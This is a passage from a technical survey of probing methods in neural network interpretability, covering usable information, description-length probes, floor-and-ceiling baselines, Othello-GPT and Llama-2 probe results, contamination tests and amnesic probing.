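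Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. This is true, but it is also true of an untrained network, because the proof covers random weights. Mutual information also does not depend on how faint a signal is. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart, and that difference counts as much as a larger one.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that makes the problem clearer:

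$$H_q(Y\mid A)=H(Y)-I(Y;A)+\text{the probe's error}.$$

If no layer loses information, the first two terms on the right are the same for every layer. When a probe does better on layer 8 than on layer 3, the whole difference therefore comes from the error term. In the bound, this term represents estimation error, but it is the only term that depends on what the network has done with the input.

BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText embeddings, which ignore context. But in experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, because BERT's activations were harder for the probes to use. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network, and they called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

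### The trouble with estimating it

Mutual information is also hard to estimate if the target has many possible values. One popular estimator trains a network to identify which of the $K$ targets in a batch belongs to each example's activations. The estimate is $\log K$ minus the network's loss. The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed $\log K$, as *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives. With 1,024 examples in a batch, the limit is 10 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that a rival estimator without this bias has high variance.

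Some interesting targets are well above such limits. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its own syntax tree. The estimator would need a batch of about 2.5 billion sentences to produce a value that high.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that other methods face a similar limit. If a method gives a lower bound that is correct 99% of the time for any data distribution, then with $N$ samples that bound will almost never exceed $2\ln N+5$ nats, which is about 47 bits for a million samples. This is because samples provide little information about rare values. A million draws without a repeat could come from a distribution with infinitely many values, or from one with five trillion equally likely values, which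 would produce no repeat about 90% of the time.

Most probes avoid this problem. A yes-or-no target has at most 1 bit of entropy, which is easy to estimate by counting labels. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, much as a probing study does, although this loses the guarantee if the target's entropy is hard to estimate.

### Usable information

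Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everyone else they are worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use:

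$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[A](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A).$$

Here $f[A](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the correct answer, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest that any of them can reach without the activations. The difference is the *usable information*, also called V-information. It is never negative if the family allows a predictor to ignore its input, and it equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function.

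For logistic regression, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the ordinary entropy of the target. A researcher who subtracts a linear probe's cross-entropy from it does the same calculation as Pimentel and colleagues, but can now read the result as an estimate of what a linear predictor can extract. That estimate is about right if the training data suffice, though the same number may be far too low as an estimate of mutual information. The best predictor in this family is easy to find because the problem is convex. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) warns that when the predictor is a language model, one can only assume that training has found the best one.

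Computation can create usable information. The data-processing inequality assumes that the observer can compute $f$ itself, but a restricted observer may not be able to. If $\mathcal V$ contains ordinary ways of reading text but no way of breaking codes, decrypting the message raises its usable information about the plans from almost none to a lot. In the same way, a layer can make a target easier to predict without receiving any new information about the input.

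The familiar $R^2$ turns out to be a special case. Let the family consist of bell curves with variance ½ whose centre is a linear function $\hat y(A)$ of the activations. The negative logarithm of such a curve's density (in nats) is $(y-\hat y)^2$ plus a constant, so the best predictor minimises the squared error. Without the activations, the best it can do is guess the average, and its expected squared error is the variance of $Y$. The constants cancel:

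$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\min\mathbb E\big[(Y-\hat y(A))^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)\cdot R^2 .$$

If an agent's column in a maze has a variance of 4 and the best linear probe predicts it with a mean squared error of 1, the usable information is 3 and $R^2$ is 0.75.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more data. For linear regression with small weights, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples and doesn't depend on the number of activations. But the bound is loose. If the activations and the target have length at most 1, the bound with 10,000 examples is about 0.32 nats, for a quantity that can't exceed 0.5 nats.

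### Information that a linear probe cannot use

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. A network has two independent activations, $a$ and $b$. Each is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. The target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| $a$ | $b$ | Target | Product $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
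| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The target is 1 in half of the cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two activations together determine it, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. But the linearly usable information is zero. The average activations are $(0,0)$ in both classes, so the best fit has zero weights, as it did for the residuals of the reasoning-mode problems, and the probe always outputs 0.5. AUROC is consistent with this, since it is 0.5 for every direction in the plane. Accuracy is less reliable here, because a straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side.

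Suppose the next layer computes the product $ab$ and adds it as a third activation. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the product is a function of $a$ and $b$. But a linear probe can now put a weight of $-k$ on the product, which gives a cross-entropy of $\log_2(1+e^{-k})$ bits. This is about 0.01 bits for $k=5$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the linearly usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

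The disc colours in Othello-GPT have the same structure. A linear probe's failure can thus be a false negative.

Some researchers train a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one to find out whether information is missing or just encoded nonlinearly. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) did this for the ingredients a language model would leave out of a dish. A baseline that always gave the more common answer for each ingredient was 77.4% accurate, and the best probe, a nonlinear one at layer 24, reached 83.8%. But the model itself was 87.8% accurate when asked which ingredients it would avoid, so both probes had missed something the model could work out, perhaps because answering the question involved more computation. If a small nonlinear probe also fails, that shows only that probes of its kind can't extract the target with the available data.

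### Counting the effort

Usable information doesn't depend on how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that does. Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send each label in $-\log_2 p(y\mid a)$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

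The *online code* does so by having both of them train the same probe as they go:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these labels. They use the same settings and random seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels, which brings the total to 0.2%.
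4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. The alternative, a *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly. Weights that need high precision cost more bits.

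Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which a probe can only memorise. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
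| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags is almost twice as long. Code length is also more stable than accuracy. The random seed determined which of the two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but the first layer always had the shorter code. The variational code ranked the layers the same way.

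The comparison with an untrained network is less clear-cut. In a second experiment, encoding part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits with the word embeddings, 192 with ELMo's first layer and 294 with a random layer on top of the same embeddings. The random layer therefore saves 168 kilobits, or 62% of the 270 that the trained layer saves. Most of the saving doesn't require any training above the embeddings, though Voita and Titov emphasise the gap between the trained and random layers.

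Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure information separately for each amount of training data and plot the result as a curve. Their *Bayesian mutual information* can be negative, because a learner with few examples may do worse with the activations than without them. Suppose that a learner watches two independent fair coins and starts with the belief that they are twice as likely to match as to differ. Without seeing the first coin, its cross-entropy for the second is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin it is

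$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13\approx1.085,$$

so the first coin provides −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect with BERT, whose large activations made predictions worse when training data were very scarce. With unlimited data, their measure converges to usable information.

### Information beyond a baseline

A confound that agrees with a balanced yes-or-no target in 95% of cases leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the target. A linear probe that detects only the confound therefore extracts 0.71 bits of usable information about the target. The probe would also have a short code, because its rule is easy to learn. Replacing accuracy with an information measure doesn't correct for the confound, because the confound is informative about the target in the probing data.

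*Conditional probing*, the method that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper, can help if the researcher knows the confound. They wanted to find out what a layer adds to the word embeddings. The usual approach was to train one probe on each and subtract the scores. But a layer might keep only those facts about grammar that the word itself doesn't settle. Most words have one usual part of speech, so this layer would score worse than the embeddings and seem to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. The difference estimates

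$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A,B)=I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y\mid B).$$

For ELMo's part-of-speech information, subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had lost some of the information that the embeddings already provide, and subtraction had lowered its score for this loss. Conditional probing still ranked the first layer higher, whereas selectivity had ranked the second layer higher. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditioning made no difference for sentiment or for names of people and places.

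A confound can also serve as the baseline. In the 95% example, a probe that detects the target perfectly adds 0.29 bits of information about the target beyond what the confound provides, and a probe that detects only the confound adds nothing. If the target and confound always agree, the confound leaves no uncertainty about the target, so the result is zero whatever the activations contain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a declared set of information about the input, as its "floor".

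A positive result from conditional probing can mean only that the activation helps to decode information about the target that the baseline already contained. This happens, for example, when the baseline is the target plus noise and the activation is that noise alone.

### Comparing two networks

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends usable information from targets to comparisons between networks. It starts from *stitching*, which means running an input through the early layers of one network, passing the activations through a small trained map, and feeding the result to the later layers of another. If the combination performs as well as the second network alone, the first network's activations supply everything those later layers need for the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the increase in cross-entropy from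 stitching equals the usable information that the second network's activations would add to the first's. Here the family of predictors consists of the second network's later layers, with or without the map in front.

They also measure how well one set of activations predicts the other, taking the lower $R^2$ of the two directions as the score. Across 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers, the score rose whenever they allowed a larger family of maps, from rotations to rotations with rescaling and then to any linear map with an offset. Two layers can therefore look different under one family and nearly identical under a larger one. Two popular similarity measures, CKA and RSA, closely followed the score for rotations with rescaling ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91), so they seem to involve an implicit choice of family.

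Two layers that were similar in this sense could replace each other on a task. Many pairs that predicted each other poorly could too, presumably because they differed only in details that the task doesn't require. The experiments cover only image models, none of them transformers, and Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that users must choose the family themselves.

### Which family?

Researchers disagree about which type of probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) favored the strongest probe. Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, recommend the least expressive probe unless there is a reason to use a more complex one. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the choice should depend on the goal of the research. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't name a correct family of probes and treat each family as a hypothesis about how the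 network encodes the target. Measuring description length doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the sender and receiver of the labels also have to agree on a type of probe.

For an alarm, choosing the family of probes is fairly easy, because it consists of whatever probes are practical to run. The choice is harder when we want to know what information the network itself can extract. At the last layer, the network multiplies the activations by a matrix and turns the result into word probabilities, which is a good argument for using linear probes there. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that activations contain more than the next-word predictions, and at earlier layers, the computation that follows is not linear.

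The most specific proposal, made by Pimentel and colleagues in 2022, is that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. In a transformer, only attention heads combine information from several tokens, so they built a probe for syntax trees with the structure of one attention head and trained its weights. Of an estimated 31.2 bits of syntactic information, the probe extracted 28.0 from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. The attention probe did much worse on an untrained network, so training had put syntax in a form that a head could use.

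This doesn't mean that any head uses it. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads with their original weights, none produced anything close to a syntax tree. The probe measures what a head could extract if someone trained it to do so, but BERT's heads were trained for something else. The probe also covers only one head, while later layers combine many heads and other components.

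A family with the same architecture as the later layers, but with weights free to vary, would be so large that its usable information might again be close to mutual information. Fixing the weights at their actual values would limit the family to what the network computes. But the network outputs next-word probabilities, not parts of speech or positions in a maze, so a researcher would still have to decide how those probabilities should reflect the target. Nobody has yet identified a family between these extremes that matches what a network's later layers can use.

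## Comparing a probe score with what the input already gives away

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations. A probe can roughly locate one of these places, "Iowa's Dallas County", by detecting the word "Iowa", but a simple text-matching program could do the same. The probe's score therefore reflects both the information already in the name and what the model adds.

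### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg tries to separate the two by comparing each probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs. The *ceiling* is the score that a predictor could reach from everything the model receives. The gap between them is the *headroom*. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the target and declare the simple inputs before looking at any probe score.
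2. Train several kinds of predictor on the simple inputs alone. The held-out score of the best one is the floor. Garg used ridge regression, a small neural network and two ensembles of decision trees.
3. Train the same kinds of predictor on the full input to estimate the ceiling. If the process that generated the data is known, compute the ceiling exactly. If neither is possible, set it to 1.
4. Compute the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

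$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}} .$$

For a numerical target $T$, simple inputs $O$ and full input $I$, the exact reference points are

$$\text{floor}=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},\qquad \text{ceiling}=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)} .$$

These are the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$. No probe can score above the exact ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the input. A probe can score below the floor, in which case $U$ is negative.

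Garg applied the method to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The target measured how precisely a group of cells determines a gene's activity, and the simple input was the sequencing depth, roughly how much genetic material the lab had counted in each cell. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97. On another it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom between floor and ceiling on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so the large difference between the raw scores came almost entirely from the difference between the datasets.

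### When the data lose information

Garg's main experiment uses artificial data, for which both reference points can be computed exactly. A small transformer learns to do meta-analysis, which means combining several studies of the same effect into one estimate. Study $i$ reports an effect $x_i$ and the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of its sampling error. The studies also differ from each other for real, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the transformer never receives. To combine them well, it should weight each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total weight,

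$$T=\log\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2},$$

and the simple inputs are the reported variances. A predictor can do better than the floor only by inferring $\tau^2$ from how widely the reported effects scatter.

Garg then tested the transformer on much noisier studies than it had trained on. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which makes the representation look damaged.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
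|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell further than the score, so the probe recovered a slightly larger share of what was left. Conditional probing would not have shown this, because it has a baseline but no ceiling, and its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

Headroom can disappear in two ways. With *weak target sensitivity*, the target stops depending on the hidden variable. If every $\sigma_i^2$ is huge, adding $\tau^2$ hardly changes the weights, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. With *weak identification*, the input stops revealing the hidden variable. If the studies are very noisy, their scatter contains little evidence about $\tau^2$, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case. Let $Z$ be the hidden variable and $X$ the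 evidence that the full input adds to $O$. If a change of one unit in $Z$ moves the target by at most $L$, and no change in $Z$ can move it by more than $M$, then

$$\text{headroom}\le\frac{\mathbb E[L^2\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{headroom}\le\frac{M^2\,I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\operatorname{Var}(T)},$$

with the mutual information in nats. Noisier studies push in both directions at once, but the falling ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the lost headroom.

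Garg concludes that the data lost information but the representation did not. This holds for the target and for $\tau^2$ itself, whose share of headroom went from 0.84 to 0.85. But the transformer did get worse at its task. Its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that is told $\tau^2$ on the original data, and more than twice the ideal estimator's on the noisier data. Missing information about $\tau^2$ can hardly explain this, since a rough calculation suggests that an estimator that always assumed the average $\tau^2$ would do only a few percent worse than the ideal one. Something else in the transformer's computation must have failed, and the share of headroom does not show it.

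### The Othello board

The method applies most clearly to Othello-GPT, a standard test case for whether networks that predict sequences build a model of the world behind those sequences. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

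*Emergent World Representations* trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per move, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only a list of squares, such as "A4", and learns to predict the next one without being given the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

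Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. A further experiment tested whether the network uses this information by editing its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then comparing the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

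*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* switched the probe's labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", which raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6% and made the nonlinear probe unnecessary. Simply adding a probe's direction to the activations then changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier edits had, with 0.10 mismatches on average. The paper treats this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Black and white seem like natural labels to a spectator, but the rules are the same for both players.

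Later work supports the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similar accuracies with the relative labels, and a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

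Garg asked how much of the board a predictor could get right without working out any flips. The table lists three sets of simple inputs, each richer than the last, and the share of the headroom above each that linear probes recover. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white | Share, black/white | Share, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
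| The same, plus the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The last set of inputs shows the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A predictor with these inputs is right on 80% of all squares, but only 64% of occupied ones. The linear black/white probe is right on 74% of all squares, so disc placement alone can explain its score. The linear mine/theirs probe reaches 99%, while a predictor with the same inputs reaches 81% on that task, so the probe must be using information about the effects of flips.

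The share of −0.30 is misleadingly low because it compares a linear probe with a floor from decision trees. With a linear floor, the share is −0.07, and adding the activations to the simple inputs changes the accuracy by −0.001. So a linear readout of black and white is not much less accurate than disc placement alone, but combining the two doesn't improve accuracy.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe recovered only 45% of the headroom, but it had about 4,700 training positions per square, far fewer than the original probes. Its accuracy was 89%. The original nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate and would recover roughly 90% of the headroom above the same floor, although the two test sets contain somewhat different mixes of positions.

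### Places, truth and users

For the place names, Garg built the floor from strings of two to four characters and set the ceiling to 1. Gurnee and Tegmark had also probed for dates, such as when a historical figure lived or when a headline appeared. The table gives $R^2$ for their probes on the largest model, Llama-2-70B.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
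| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling explains a surprising amount, but the probes for places worldwide are still far above the floor, while those for New York are not. The largest model did best on New York, which led Gurnee and Tegmark to suggest that larger models may form a map of the city. But the names often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model might simply use those clues better. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on boroughs they had not been trained on, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

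For the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark, the floor was the accuracy of predicting whether a statement is true from its words and letter strings. It was near 50% on most datasets, because the wording of a claim about a city doesn't reveal whether the claim is true. But it was 99% on statements that one number is larger than another, and 97% on statements that one is smaller. A probe trained and tested on those statements could succeed by tracking their wording instead of their truth.

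Transfer between datasets is better evidence. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97%. When the training data were statements about cities, some of them negated, and the test data were negated translations, the text classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96 to 99%.

In another transfer test, a text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the correct answer for the same numbers was reversed. The probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on Llama-2-70B was right 55% of the time. Garg doesn't compute a share when the floor is well below chance, because a reversed cue doesn't provide a sensible zero point.

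The weakest published result comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and took their success as evidence that the model builds an internal model of the user. Their best probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but Garg's text classifiers were 92 to 98% accurate, and each probe was within the margin of error of its floor. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the chats while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was supposed to reveal that attribute. Some of the clues seem to come from the style of the model that wrote the chat, because text classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's chats were only 76 to 90% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's.

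The share is useless when there is so little headroom. A second probe for education, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, was 93% accurate against a floor of 97%, and this four-point shortfall produces a share of −1.17.

### How far to trust the result

A network may represent the target even when the probe scores no higher than the floor. A model could infer a user's age, keep track of it and adapt its answers to it, but if the text makes the age obvious, a probe would still score no higher than a text classifier. A real example is Othello-GPT, which represents the board and uses it even though its linear black/white probe scores below the floor.

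The theory also fits the language-model results less well than the meta-analysis, where the simple inputs leave out the reported effects. The spelling of a place name, by contrast, contains everything that Llama-2 receives. With enough labelled examples, a predictor could learn the location of every name, and the floor would equal the ceiling. Garg acknowledges this and reads these floors as what a predictor can learn from the text with the probe's own training data, which makes them estimates of the information usable with a limited number of labels. The headroom is then whatever the language model adds through its earlier training or its computation.

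A weak floor inflates the share of headroom a probe appears to recover. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier on word counts to detect toxic text, and its AUROC was 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would recover 70% of the headroom if the floor were 0.836, but only 48% if it were 0.904. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates the share. When Garg used only linear predictors for the meta-analysis, the estimated ceiling on the original data dropped from 0.82 to 0.63, and the share rose from 0.78 to 0.95. For the language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1, which lowers any positive share, so this error and the error from a weak floor partly offset each other by an unknown amount.

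Some studies leave out the ceiling. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, reports the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the strongest text baseline. This is simpler and avoids dividing by a tiny gap between baseline and ceiling, but a five-point gain over a 60% baseline doesn't mean the same thing as a five-point gain over a 90% baseline.

The choice of simple inputs matters more than any of these details. In Othello, it moved the same probe from 0.33 to −0.30. Including a program that simulates the flips would predict the board perfectly and leave no headroom. The same choice arises with place names. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that linear probes can also decode coordinates and dates from plain word embeddings, because words for nearby places tend to occur together. *World Properties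 without World Models* (2026) uses such embeddings as a baseline. A floor based on them would probably be higher than the spelling floor, and it would test a different claim, namely that a language model adds something to statistics about which words occur together. Garg recommends reporting a series of floors if there is no obvious choice, as in the Othello table.

A probe that beats a floor may still rely on cues the floor leaves out. The floor for truth doesn't measure how probable a statement is, so a probe that detected probability instead of truth could easily beat it. Test data on which the known cues mislead can help. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries written this way to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only baselines.

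### A stricter design for benchmark contamination

Braun faced a similar problem with benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A probe trained to distinguish the suspect questions from comparable unseen ones can succeed by detecting topic or style.

Braun therefore trains a second classifier on *nuisance features*, which should not depend on whether the model has memorised anything. They include averaged word embeddings, short strings of characters, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probability of the text under an unrelated language model. Garg's floors do not include this last feature. The *excess separability* is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy.

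In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest value of this gap across layers raised a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the gap grew. A floor built from thousands of letter strings and a few hundred labelled statements could be too low for the same reason. Choosing the best of several predictors, as Garg does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

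Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Each layer's accuracy $A_\ell$ gets a weight $w_\ell$, and the weights sum to zero. Any fixed baseline $B$ then cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell-B)=\sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell .$$

This is enough only if surface differences are equally easy to detect at every layer. When they became easier to detect with depth in the simulations, the false-alarm rate reached 72%. Braun therefore splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, trains the same probes on this split and subtracts their weighted sum. The split works as a placebo because the model has memorised nothing in either group. This correction brought the false-alarm rate back to 5%.

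Braun also draws no conclusion if the nuisance classifier can tell the two sets apart. On WikiMIA, a popular test set of older and newer Wikipedia texts, the classifier was 86% accurate. By this standard, the role-played chats would not support a conclusion either. The standard suits tests for contamination, since a text should not reveal whether a model was trained on it. For a target such as a user's age, it would exclude most natural conversations.

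The design has not yet detected contamination in a real model, even one whose developers had deliberately put questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data 7 or 50 times. One of the four tests on PIQA initially gave $p=0.0075$. But when Braun repeated the placebo split with eight random seeds, the correction varied more than the distribution it was meant to correct, and accounting for this variation raised $p$ to 0.0745.

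The floors are also estimates. The 95% interval for the New York floor is 0.29 to 0.37, so the share that Llama-2-70B's probe recovers could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.10.

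## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can score far above every baseline by reading information that the model never uses. The usual test is to edit that information in the activations partway through the computation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as it should if the model used the information. It is hard to change only that information, and many of the problems arise when a probe is used to choose what to change.

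### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. If it uses parts of speech, deleting them from the activations should make its predictions worse. To delete a property, they used *iterative null-space projection*:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction $w$ from every activation vector, which leaves the probe nothing to read:
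$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. It may find the property in another direction, so remove that direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer.

A property with many values has one direction per value, and each round removes them all. Elazar and colleagues applied this removal to BERT's last layer and passed the result to the part that predicts words. One control removed the same number of random directions, to check whether any edit of that size does damage. The other gave the true label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer, to see whether the missing property alone explained the damage.

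BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before the edits, which is high because the words were visible in its input. All the figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
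| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't track a property's importance, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (0.09 in absolute value, $p=0.87$). But they compared only six properties, and a correlation across six must reach about 0.89 to be significant. The comparison also makes properties that take many directions to remove look more important. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves little information of any kind, and removing as many random directions does almost as much damage. If we subtract the random control's damage from each property's damage, the correlation rises to 0.58, which is still compatible with chance.

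The phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes found them about 25 points more accurately than guessing would, and removing information about them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and keep the information in later layers without using it. When they hid the words from BERT, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

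Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 with a cruder edit. For each property, they removed the same number of attention heads, choosing those that mattered most to that property, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Probe accuracy again did not reflect how much performance dropped, though they note that the removed heads may carry other information.

### A slanted probe deletes the wrong thing

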